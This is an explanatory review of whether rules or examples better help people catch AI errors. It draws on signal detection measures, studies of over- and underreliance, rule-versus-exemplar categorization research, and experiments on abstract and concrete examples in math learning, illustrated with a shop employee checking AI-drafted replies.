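# Examples or rules: which helps people catch AI errors?

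## What catching a model error means and how it is measured

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system's output and steps in when something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Much of the work is repeatedly judging whether an output is right or wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that oversight cannot work unless people detect errors reliably.

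People who check AI output can get help from rules or examples. A rule is a general statement that covers many cases, such as "the model is unreliable on short reviews". An example is a single case, with or without a comment. Studies of AI assistance have used several different measures of how well people catch wrong output, and which format helps more depends on the measure.

An overseer is a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. For example, a shop employee might review AI-drafted replies to customers. If a customer asks whether she can return boots she bought in a sale, the draft might promise her 30 days and free postage. The employee could check every draft against the returns policy, but that could take as much work as writing the replies without AI.

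### What a rule or an example can be about

If *f* gives the correct answer for an input and *g* gives the model's answer, an error is any input on which *f* and *g* differ. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviews 32 studies that tested whether explanations help people understand a model. Every measure in those studies concerned how the model decides, where it fails, or what the correct answer is. Either examples or rules could convey each of these kinds of knowledge.

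| Subject | As a rule | As an example |
|---|---|---|
| How the model decides | The system takes its answer from the help page whose wording is closest to the question. | A question about returning boots, next to the page on boot sizes from which the system took its answer. |
| Where the model fails | Drafts about orders from abroad often get the postage wrong. | A draft that promised free returns to a customer in Norway, who in fact had to pay. |
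| What correct work looks like | A correct reply on returns gives the deadline and names who pays the postage. | A reply that an experienced colleague wrote to a similar question. |

An employee who knows where the model fails knows which drafts to check closely, but she still has to find the right answer. She can apply a standard for correct work to any draft, whether a person or a model wrote it. Knowing how the model decides helps her least directly, because she still has to work out when that method goes wrong. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this point. Without assumptions about what people already know about the task, an explanation can improve their understanding of how the model decides, but not of its errors or the correct answers. For example, the page on boot sizes helps the employee only because she already knows that such pages contain nothing about returns.

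Some of these differences disappear in a task with only two possible answers, because anyone who sees the model's answer and knows it is wrong also knows the right one. The shop's employee, however, can be certain that the postage in a draft is wrong without knowing what it should be.

An experiment that compares a rule about where the model fails with an example of correct work changes both the content and the format, so its result cannot show which format is better.

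### Training before the work and help during it

The shop could teach its employee about the system before her first shift, or it could put information beside each draft as she reads. Training people about a particular AI system before they start working with it is called onboarding. A typical lesson is a failure pattern, which describes a type of input the model often gets wrong. An explanation appears beside an output and is meant to show why the system gave it. Gaube and colleagues also separate the two, counting overseers' knowledge and skills among the human factors in oversight, and explanations and interfaces among the technical ones.

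Training helps only if the employee remembers it and recognises that it applies to a new draft. Help beside the draft doesn't require either, but she has to spend time reading it for every draft. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. In their maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated AI, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers earned more money.

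Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation helps a real person by making that information easier to use, which is why they want researchers to judge explanations by the decisions people make with them. The proof also assumes that the ideal reasoner knows how inputs relate to outcomes. A new employee lacks this knowledge, and learning a failure pattern gives her some of it.

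### One hundred drafts, three reviewers

Suppose the system writes 100 drafts, of which 20 are wrong. The hit rate is the share of those 20 wrong drafts that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of the 80 correct drafts that the reviewer flags.

| | Wrong drafts flagged (of 20) | Correct drafts flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the AI | d′ |
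|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 88% | 76% | 2.1 |
| Reviewer B | 16 | 32 | 80% | 40% | 64% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Reviewer C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | undefined |

A and B catch the same number of errors, but B also flags four times as many good drafts. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise, separates the ability to tell wrong from right from the general readiness to flag. It assumes that every draft leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, that wrong drafts leave a stronger one on average, and that the reviewer flags whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

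d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the calculation. The result is 2.12 for A (0.84 − (−1.28)) and 1.09 for B (0.84 − (−0.25)). If B raised the threshold enough to flag only 10% of correct drafts, B's hit rate would drop to about 43%. A higher hit rate alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a training course, since the course may only have made people warier.

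The d′ formula fails for Reviewer C, because z has no finite value at a rate of 0 or 1. Researchers usually apply a correction. One, which appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. It gives C a d′ of about 0.5, even though C did not distinguish wrong drafts from correct ones. That value arises only because there are four times as many correct drafts as wrong ones, and a reader who saw the raw rates would not be misled.

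Researchers who study AI advice more often use the term reliance. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is correct. By these definitions, C overrelies on all 20 wrong drafts and A on four, while B underrelies on 32 correct ones. Some researchers apply a stricter test, in which people answer alone before seeing the AI's answer and overrely only if they then abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already matches the AI's. An employee who believed all along that returns from Norway were free did not rely on the AI when she approved that draft. Her approval still counts as a miss in error detection, because the customer got a wrong reply.

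Labels vary too. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" means accepting correct advice, so Reviewer C would have a perfect hit rate.

### Why accuracy, agreement and confidence are poor substitutes

C has higher overall accuracy than B (80% against 64%), even though C lets every wrong reply go out to a customer. Someone who flagged 24 drafts at random would average about 66%, also slightly above B. Accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is right, so people who defer to a good system score well. An employee who would get 70% of the replies right alone can reach 80% by approving every draft unread. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise the same doubt about studies in which explanations improved performance, because where the AI was better than the people, blind trust would also have produced the gain. Whether B is more useful to the shop than C depends on how harmful a wrong reply is compared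 with a needless check, and accuracy counts them equally.

Agreement with the AI is no better as a measure. C agrees with every draft, and the person drawing lots agrees with as many as A does. Yet these measures are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because each included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported decision accuracy and eight reported the rate of agreement, while 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. Twenty used lay participants and seven used a simulated AI, so their results may not apply to professionals who check current models.

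Self-rated confidence measures how the overseer feels about the work, and an overseer who has missed an error may still feel confident. In the coding-agent experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 hidden defects they had failed to fix.

Studies that report both rates are more informative. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) altered some of an AI's scores for teaching videos to make them wrong, then showed the scores to 12 experts. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of 80 correct scores. At those rates, they had B's sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.1) and A's reluctance to flag. They caught larger planted errors more often, disagreeing with 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

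Noticing an error and correcting it are also different outcomes. Dong and colleagues found that experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, against 17% of the cases where the AI was right. That gap is hard to interpret because the experts had already scored each video without the AI, and anyone who distrusted its score could keep their own. Dissanayake and colleagues set a more demanding test by requiring participants to repair the defect, and 28 of 71 attempts succeeded.

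### When errors are rare

Twenty wrong drafts in a hundred is a high rate for a system in daily use. As errors become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in about half the trials with one where they appeared in 30% or fewer, mostly 2 to 5%. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent" (a standardised difference of 1.80), while d′ did not reliably change. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

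A change of threshold alone can greatly lower a reviewer's hit rate. If Reviewer A kept a d′ of 2.12 but came to flag only 1% of correct drafts, A's hit rate would fall from 80% to about 42%. Inattention may add to this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Reading a draft reply differs from scanning an X-ray, so it is uncertain whether the effect would be as large.

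Checking less can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it through wastes 600, then checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The figures are illustrative, and Lijo has not tested the model on people. Someone also has to know the error rate first, and showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85% would take 352 checked drafts without a single error.

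The same arithmetic makes an overseer's skill hard to measure. A caught 16 of 20 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94% for the true hit rate. If only 1% of drafts were wrong, the shop would have to give A about 2,000 drafts to include 20 errors. A's good work would also look bad if judged by accuracy. Out of 1,000 drafts, A would catch eight of the ten errors but flag 99 correct drafts, for an accuracy of 90%, while C would score 99%.

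Experimenters make up for the shortage of errors by planting them. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores shown to their experts. An error rate that high lets experimenters collect enough data in an afternoon, but if the pattern from visual search holds, it also makes people more willing to flag scores than they would be at work. The hit rate from such an experiment is therefore likely to be higher than in daily use, and d′ is the safer measure to apply there.

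## Theories of judging new cases by rule or by resemblance

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people classify a new case. In one, people apply a rule, checking a few features and ignoring the rest. In the other, they compare the new case with cases they remember. The shop employee who sorts drafts into right and wrong is also classifying cases, so each account implies something about which errors she will catch. The experiments behind these accounts used invented animals, abstract figures and medical cases, not AI output, so any conclusion about people overseeing AI is an inference.

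Suppose the employee knows that drafts about orders from abroad often get the postage wrong. If she applies this as a rule, she looks at the delivery address and ignores what the customer bought. If she instead compares new drafts with one bad draft she remembers, about a customer returning boots from Norway, it also matters whether the order is for boots, and the customer's tone may matter too.

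### Resemblance as a calculation

The best-known account of resemblance is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986. It assumes that people store every case they meet together with its label, and that a new case brings all of them to mind, the closest ones most strongly. Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c · distance)

The distance between two cases is the sum of their differences on each feature, with more weight given to features the person attends to. The constant c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The probability that the person gives the new case a label is that label's share of the total similarity.

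Say the employee remembers three drafts, two failures and one sound one, and c is 1.

| Remembered draft | Distance from the new draft | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 0.368 |
| Failure | 3 | 0.050 |
| Sound | 2 | 0.135 |

P(failure) = (0.368 + 0.050) / (0.368 + 0.050 + 0.135) ≈ 0.76

Almost all of the suspicion comes from the nearest failure. If c were 2, the probability would rise to 0.88. If c were 0, all three drafts would count equally and the probability would be 0.67. When c is very large, only the nearest case matters, and some researchers who train people to work with AI use this kind of nearest-neighbour model to represent a user's trust. Sound drafts matter as much as failures. If the employee also remembered a sound draft at distance 1, the probability of "failure" would drop from 0.76 to 0.45.

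People who judge by resemblance can seem to follow a rule if they attend to only one feature. As Nosofsky points out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), the exponential formula makes similarities multiply across features, so two cases are highly similar only if they match on all of them. But a feature that gets no attention adds no distance. If the employee attends only to the destination, a lamp going back from Japan is as close to the Norwegian failure as another pair of boots from Norway. She will then act much as if she had the rule, though she only remembers a case. A short comment beside an example ("look at the destination") might therefore have much the same effect as a rule.

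This is also why the two accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment. Nosofsky and Johansen (2000) argue that shifts of attention let a model that uses only stored cases reproduce many results that others had taken as evidence of rules. Tenenbaum (1999) treats rules and similarity as special cases of one Bayesian way of generalizing, but allows that the distinction may still describe how the mind carries out that generalization. The dispute matters less for designing training than it might seem, because people can respond differently to a new case even if a single mechanism produces their responses.

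### Rules with exceptions

Many researchers think people use both rules and resemblance. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) note that people have a strong impression of forming rules when they learn categories, which helped bring rule models back into favour. In a rule-plus-exception model, a person keeps a simple rule and memorises the cases that break it. The employee might distrust every draft about a foreign order unless the order is from Ireland, where the shop charges domestic postage.

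Erickson and Kruschke studied such categories in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions* (1996), and in 1998 they published a model called ATRIUM. One part of it applies rules, another compares the case with stored examples, and a gate decides how much weight each gets:

P(label) = g · P(label from the rule) + (1 − g) · P(label from resemblance)

The weight g varies from case to case, and the model learns it from feedback. Resemblance gets more weight when a case is close to a memorised exception, and the rule gets more weight elsewhere. Suppose a domestic draft reads much like the Norwegian failure, and the rule gives a 0.10 chance of failure while resemblance gives 0.76. With equal weights, the result is 0.43. The employee would be more suspicious than the rule warrants, but less than if she relied on memory alone.

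Whether people judge mainly by rule or by resemblance seems to depend on the material. Rouder and Ratcliff, in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006), found that people relied on rules when items were easy to confuse and on remembered examples when items were distinct. Drafts from one AI system tend to share a tone and layout, which would make them easier to confuse and so favour rules. A striking error is more distinct, so people may remember it as an example.

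### Following the example despite the rule

If a person has a rule that settles every case, remembered examples should be irrelevant. Allen and Brooks tested this in *Specializing the operation of an explicit rule* (1991). They told people that an imaginary animal was a "builder" if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) and a "digger" otherwise. People practised on eight drawings, then sorted eight new ones. Each new animal was identical to a practised one except that it had gained or lost its spots. Remembering the old animal helped when this change left the category the same, but was misleading when it switched the category.

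People sorted the helpful twins faster or more accurately than the misleading ones, although the rule fully covered both. Having the rule still helped somewhat. Allen and Brooks asked another group to memorise the animals' categories without the rule, and that group was more likely to put a misleading twin in the same category as the animal it resembled.

Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found two flaws in the design. Spots came last in the rule, and changing the last feature can switch the category only when the first two disagree. Anyone checking the features in order therefore needed three checks for every misleading twin but only two for a helpful one. Some helpful twins also had all three of a category's features, which made them easy to classify. When they reordered the rule and compared only animals that needed three checks,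 24 students misclassified 10% of misleading twins and 6% of helpful ones, which is not a reliable difference.

They then made the twins look more like the originals by changing the body shape but not the spots. (Ten other students picked this version as closer to the original 76% of the time.) This time, 20 students got 45% of the misleading twins wrong, compared with 3% of the helpful ones. Even their correct answers took about 0.6 seconds longer on misleading twins. The students had practised the rule 40 times with feedback and had it on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout.

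Someone who went by resemblance alone would have got every misleading twin wrong, so the rule had some effect here too. But each student sorted only two of these twins, and an average error rate of 45% could mean that most students wavered between the rule and resemblance or that nearly half ignored the rule.

Another reason to be careful with this result is that, under a two-out-of-three rule, animals that look alike usually do belong together, so going by resemblance is a reasonable shortcut. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*. Their rule required three specific features, and they varied resemblance only in features the rule did not mention. In the versions of the task that Brumby and Hahn describe in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017), people saw 12 items that fitted the rule, three times each, and then judged 96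 new ones. They made few errors (5 to 9% on average), but were quicker to accept a valid item if it resembled the ones they had seen.

Resemblance still influenced people when they learned after each answer whether they had been right, even though it did not help them. By contrast, when Brumby and Hahn gave feedback to a computer model that could choose between a rule and stored examples, it learned to avoid the examples, so the effect of resemblance shrank. Resemblance harmed people's performance only slightly in this task, however. The 45% error rate came from a task with near-identical twins and a more complicated rule.

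In Allen's doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (1990), people usually noticed their mistakes on misleading items at once, which suggests that they still used the rule to monitor their answers. This might help an employee who can take back a reply for a few seconds after approving it. Taking much more time did not remove the effect, and fewer than half of the people questioned about their errors considered resemblance as a cause. Misleading items were also more disruptive when most of the surrounding items were familiar, as they would be in a queue of routine drafts.

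Allen found no such effect when the animals appeared as written lists of features. The effect could still occur with written drafts, because a list removes most of what makes a case memorable, and prose can evidently remind people of earlier cases. Young (2009) taught people rules for simplified psychiatric diagnoses using short written case descriptions, then gave them new cases that supported two diagnoses. Familiar wording of the symptoms swayed their judgements, as did familiar patient details with no diagnostic value.

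### Doctors who have seen a similar case

Brooks and his colleagues looked for the same effect in medicine, where students learn explicit diagnostic rules and then see many patients. In *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task* (1991), Brooks, Norman and Allen ran three experiments with medical residents and general practitioners. The doctors saw some cases of skin disease and later diagnosed new ones. Some new cases looked like an earlier case of the same disease, and others were of the same disease but looked different.

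An earlier case helped doctors more when the new case looked like it. If the earlier case had only brought the disease to mind, it would have helped equally whether or not the two looked alike. Forgetting the disease's name doesn't explain the effect either, because the doctors chose from a list that always included the right answer. The effect was still present after two weeks, and it was about the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for alternative diagnoses before choosing. Telling reviewers to think harder may therefore not stop a misleading memory from influencing them. In *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* (1997), Norman and Brooks estimated that resemblance to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology.

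Examples can also distort a rule while people are learning it. *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance* (Allen, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) found that the cases used to teach dermatological rules substantially biased later diagnoses. Experience does not seem to eliminate this bias. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts still made a significant proportion of their errors on slides that residents found fairly easy, and attributed such errors to confusion with similar past cases. They inferred this explanation from which slides the experts got wrong.

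Judging by resemblance may still be a good strategy for beginners. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) tested 12 medical students who had not yet begun clinical work and found that they did better with a similarity-based strategy, especially on atypical cases. Residents benefited from an analytic strategy. Twelve students are too few to settle the question, and much of the medical evidence comes from one research programme at McMaster University in Canada.

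Rules used at work are also vaguer than the rule about builders. Brooks and Hannah, in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"* (2006), give the example of lichen planus, a skin disease that textbooks describe as itchy, violet, polygonal bumps. No experienced doctor would accept a perfectly hexagonal bump, even though it is polygonal. Students learn from the description where to look, but they learn from cases what the right sort of polygon looks like. In experiments with invented animals, Brooks and Hannah found that familiar-looking features influenced people more than unfamiliar ones that fitted the rule equally well, even when people had received the rule at the start. A shop's rule that a reply must give "a clear deadline" is vague in the same way, and a few sample replies would show what counts as clear.

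### Which errors an overseer would catch

Suppose one employee knows only the rule that drafts about foreign orders often get the postage wrong, and flags every draft about a foreign order. Another has seen only ordinary, correct drafts and the Norwegian one that wrongly promised free returns, and flags any draft that reminds her of the Norwegian one. The accounts above imply roughly the following.

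| New draft | Correct? | Employee with the rule | Employee with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises free returns on boots to another customer in Norway | No | Hit | Hit |
| Quotes domestic postage for exchanging a lamp from Japan | No | Hit | Probable miss |
| Promises free returns on sale boots to a customer at home, who has to pay | No | Miss | Probable hit |
| Gives a customer at home the wrong deadline for a refund | No | Miss | Probable miss |
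| Promises free returns on faulty boots from Norway, which the shop does pay for | Yes | False alarm | Probable false alarm |
| Quotes the right postage for exchanging a lamp from Japan | Yes | False alarm | Probably passes |

The rule covers errors that look nothing like each other, as long as they fall within its terms. Suppose 25 of the 100 drafts concern foreign orders and 12 of those are wrong. Flagging all 25 catches 12 of the 20 errors (a hit rate of 60%) but also flags 13 of the 80 correct drafts (a false-alarm rate of 16%). That gives a d′ of about 1.2, and applying the rule more diligently cannot improve it. The employee could do better by using the rule to choose which drafts to check against the returns policy. If her checks were perfect, she would still catch 12 errors, with no false alarms.

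Remembering a past failure can help someone catch an error that nobody has written a rule for, such as the free returns on sale boots. It is less likely to help with an error of the same kind that looks different. Education researchers use the term "transfer" for applying a lesson to a new case that doesn't resemble the original, and they have studied it at length in mathematics. Remembering a failure also causes false alarms on correct drafts that look like it, and remembering a correct draft can make a bad one look safe.

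The generalized context model makes some less obvious predictions about which examples to show. A person who remembered only failures would flag every new draft, because failures would make up 100% of the total similarity. Training therefore needs sound drafts too, preferably ones that closely resemble the failures. But too many sound drafts can outweigh a remembered failure, even when it is the closest match to the new draft. With c at 1, a failure at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.368, while four sound drafts at distance 2 add up to 0.541, so the probability of "failure" is only 0.40. Months of good drafts could weaken the effect of training in this way, even without any loss of attention.

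The basic model also predicts poorly how people treat unfamiliar drafts. Adding 10 to every distance in the earlier calculation shrinks all three similarities by the same factor, so the answer is still 0.76. A real employee would probably notice that she had never seen anything like the new draft, and might check it for that reason alone.

To test these predictions on AI output, researchers would first need a way to measure the distance between drafts. In the animal experiments, the researchers chose the features and could ask people which version looked closer to the original. A draft has no short list of features, and two replies that differ by one digit may read almost the same though only one is right. A researcher who estimated the distances afterwards from people's judgements could make the model fit almost any result.

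The animals' relevant features were also all visible, so anyone who knew the rule and looked carefully could be certain of the answer. But an employee can't tell from a promise of free returns whether the customer is entitled to them, and neither account of categorization predicts whether a suspicious employee will check the returns policy.

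## Learning experiments on abstract and concrete examples

An employee who remembers the Norwegian failure will probably miss the lamp from Japan, because the two drafts look so different. Similarly, a mathematics student may learn to work out when two trains will meet, then get stuck when a question about rising water needs the same mathematics. Some researchers attribute this to the irrelevant details in vivid examples, which students may learn along with the principle. If that is right, what students learn from plainer examples should transfer better to new problems, and the same might hold for examples of an AI system's failures.

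The best-known evidence for this view is "The Advantage of Abstract Examples in Learning Math", which Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler published in *Science* in 2008. Newspapers took it as a reason to drop real-world examples from math lessons, and other researchers soon began to test its findings.

### Symbols, cups and a children's game

The students in the 2008 study learned a mathematical group with three elements. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one, according to certain rules. This one works like addition on a clock that has only the hours 0, 1 and 2, so 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Adding 0 changes nothing, the order of the elements doesn't matter, and every element has a partner that can be added to it to get 0.

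Some students learned the group as a set of symbols (a flag, a square and a circle) that an archaeologist was trying to interpret. Others learned it with pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or full, and had to say how much liquid would be left over after someone combined them. For example, two cups that are each two-thirds full will fill one container and leave a third. *Relevant Concreteness and Its Effects on Learning and Transfer* (Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler, 2005) describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of cups. Students always had to report a remainder, so when the liquid exactly filled a container, the answer was a full cup, which served as 0.

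All the students then took a test about a children's game from another country. In the game, children point to objects such as a vase, and a "winner" points to a final object. The experimenters did not explain the rules. They showed a few examples, told the students that the rules were like the ones they had just learned, and asked multiple-choice questions.

Trninic, Kapur and Sinha report in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* that the two groups learned their own material about equally well (averaging 80% with symbols and 76% with cups), but on the game the 18 symbol learners averaged 76% and the 20 cup learners 44%. The cup learners' score is very poor, since students in the 2005 experiment who had practised only unrelated arithmetic and matching questions scored about 45% on a similar test.

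According to Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), students who learned two or three concrete versions also did no better than chance, even when the experimenters explained how two of them were alike. Students who learned the cups and then the symbols did worse than students who learned only the symbols.

Cup learners may have transferred less because they did not see how the game resembled what they had learned. In the 2005 experiment, Kaminski and colleagues asked students to rate that similarity from 1 to 5. Symbol learners gave an average rating of 4.58 and cup learners 3.07, and many cup learners commented that they saw no relationship at all. But failing to see the similarity cannot be the only reason for weaker transfer, because colourful, patterned symbols also led to less transfer than plain black ones, even though students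 who had learned with them rated the game as highly similar.

### The abstract lesson was also an example

Both groups in the 2008 experiment received rules and examples, so the result does not show that rules work better than examples. McNeil and Fyfe (2012) reused the materials and quote from them in *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*. The symbol learners read that the order of two symbols does not change the result, and then saw one example, a flag and a circle in both orders. The cup learners read the same rule about cups, and then saw one example with two particular cups.

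Fyfe and Nathan (2018), in *Making "Concreteness Fading" More Concrete as a Theory of Instruction*, argue that nobody can write down a purely abstract representation. Even an equation has a font and spacing, and the spacing can change how people solve it. They prefer to call a plain version "idealized", a term that allows for degrees.

The experiment compared a rule with a plain example against the same rule with a detailed one. The shop could make the same comparison by giving its employee the rule about foreign orders with either the whole draft to the customer in Norway or only three lines from it: destination abroad, return postage free, postage due from the customer. The 2008 result is relevant to choosing between these versions, but not to whether the employee would do better with the rule alone, since no group of students learned from the rule alone.

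### Did the test favour the symbols?

The mathematics education researcher M. G. Jones objected in 2009 that the children's game was too much like the symbol lesson. Cups hold quantities, which people can add up and divide into wholes and remainders. A vase or flag in the game does not stand for any quantity. On this reading, the symbol learners did better because their test was closer to their lesson.

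De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, tested the objection by adding a second transfer task. They taught Belgian undergraduates with the original symbols or cups, then gave them either the children's game or a task about thirds of a pizza. The symbol learners again did better on the game (75% to 50%), but the cup learners did better on the pizza task (84% to 73%).

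De Bock and colleagues concluded that abstract lessons transfer better to abstract material and concrete lessons to concrete material. Their data also fit a simpler account, in which people transfer best to whatever resembles their lesson. Thirds of a pizza closely resemble thirds of a cup, and both tasks involve an amount. The experiment can't show how the cup learners would have done on a concrete task that didn't involve fractions or amounts. That case matters more for the shop, where a lamp from Japan is just as concrete as a pair of boots from Norway.

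The symbol learners were also more consistent, scoring nearly the same on both tasks. If someone didn't know which task was coming and each was equally likely, symbols would have been the better choice, with an average score of 74% against 67%.

### Better cups

Trninic and colleagues suspected that the cups were simply a bad example. In the original lesson, a third of a cup and two-thirds of a cup made a full cup, as everyday arithmetic suggests. But a full cup stood for 0, so students also had to accept that a full cup and a third-full cup leave a third, and that two full cups leave one. Trninic and colleagues replaced the full cup with an empty one.

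| Sum on the three-hour clock | Original cups | Revised cups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | full + full = full | empty + empty = empty |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | full + ⅓ = ⅓ | empty + ⅓ = ⅓ |
| 0 + 2 = 2 | full + ⅔ = ⅔ | empty + ⅔ = ⅔ |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ | ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ |
| 1 + 2 = 0 | ⅓ + ⅔ = full | ⅓ + ⅔ = empty |
| 2 + 2 = 1 | ⅔ + ⅔ = ⅓ | ⅔ + ⅔ = ⅓ |

Ordinary addition gives the right answer for two of the six original sums and four of the six revised ones. The revised cups produce one odd-looking result, that a third and two-thirds leave nothing. But this is what students need to learn about this kind of arithmetic, and the original cups obscured it.

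Trninic and colleagues also changed the stories, telling everyone that they were learning a children's game from another country. In the original study, symbol learners read about an archaeologist and cup learners about an employee at a detergent company, while the test was about a foreign children's game. The archaeologist story, which involved a lost civilisation, had more in common with the test than the detergent story did.

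The researchers taught 76 Swiss undergraduates, half with symbols and half with cups. All the students then took the test with arbitrary objects and a second test about containers of tennis balls. The table compares their average scores with those from the earlier studies.

| Study | Symbols, then arbitrary objects | Cups, then arbitrary objects | Symbols, then quantities | Cups, then quantities |
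|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (2008) | 76% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| De Bock and colleagues | 75% | 50% | 73% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues | 78% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The symbol learners did about equally well on arbitrary objects in all three studies, so the Swiss students were probably not just more able. Only the cup learners improved. They also learned their own material much better than the symbol learners learned theirs (95% against 70%). *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"* (2020), the version published in *Cognitive Science*, concludes that the improved concrete examples worked as well as the abstract ones or better.

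"As well as" slightly overstates the result on the test with arbitrary objects. The gap there (78% against 73%) was not statistically reliable, but with 38 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for symbols. The cup learners' lead on tennis balls was small and was no longer reliable after Trninic and colleagues removed outliers.

A final test used a number system with five elements, 0 to 4, because a student who had understood the principle should be able to extend it. Students who learned with cups scored 78% and those who learned with symbols scored 70%, but the difference was reliable only without the outliers. Numerals may remind people more of amounts than of flags, so this test might have slightly favoured the students who learned with cups.

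Trninic and colleagues guess that the empty cup mattered most. But they changed the cups and the stories together, so nobody can tell from their data how much each contributed. They also kept every student in their main analysis, whereas both earlier teams had dropped those who scored below chance on the lesson itself. In the Swiss data, only symbol learners scored that low, so dropping them would have made learning from symbols look more effective, though not by enough to change the results.

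### Starting with the cups and ending with the symbols

A teacher can use both cups and symbols through concreteness fading, which starts with a concrete version of an idea and replaces it step by step with more abstract ones. The psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed such a sequence in 1966, moving from physical objects to pictures to symbols. Students first meet the idea through cups, which they already understand, and then learn to express it in symbols that aren't tied to cups.

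McNeil and Fyfe tested this with the same three-element group. Students in the fading condition learned with the original cups, then heard that the Roman numerals I, II and III would stand for the cups, and finally that any symbols would work. Students in a second condition learned only with symbols, and those in a third learned with cups, pizza slices and tennis balls. Students in all three conditions answered 24 practice questions, and 73 students remained in the analysis.

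The students took transfer tests immediately, after a week and after three weeks, with new objects each time. Over the three tests the fading group averaged 22.9 out of 24, and the other two groups together averaged 20.0. Because McNeil and Fyfe compared the fading group with the other two combined, this result does not show that fading beats symbols alone. Much of the fading group's lead on the immediate test came from the concrete group's low scores.

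| Average score out of 24 | Immediately | After one week | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| Cups, pizza and tennis balls | 16.7 | 19.1 | 19.8 |

By the third week the concrete group had nearly caught up, even though the last test no longer showed worked-out moves for reference. McNeil and Fyfe suggest that memories become more general with time and sleep. Practice on the earlier tests may also have helped the concrete group most, since it had the most room to improve. An experiment that tests people only in the first hour will probably underestimate how well concrete examples work.

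The 2008 study found no benefit from teaching the cups and then the symbols. Students in that study heard that the two systems followed similar rules, but nobody showed them how one turned into the other. Fading may work because it makes that link explicit. If so, a shop that shows its employee a faulty draft and then a general rule should point out which words in the draft the rule applies to.

Outside mathematics, the evidence for concreteness fading is weaker. Jaakkola and Veermans (2018), in *Exploring the effects of concreteness fading across grades in elementary school science*, taught 127 children about electric circuits in a simulation. Some children worked with light bulbs throughout, while others started with bulbs and moved on to abstract resistors. The children who kept the bulbs did at least as well on transfer, and either learned more or needed less time.

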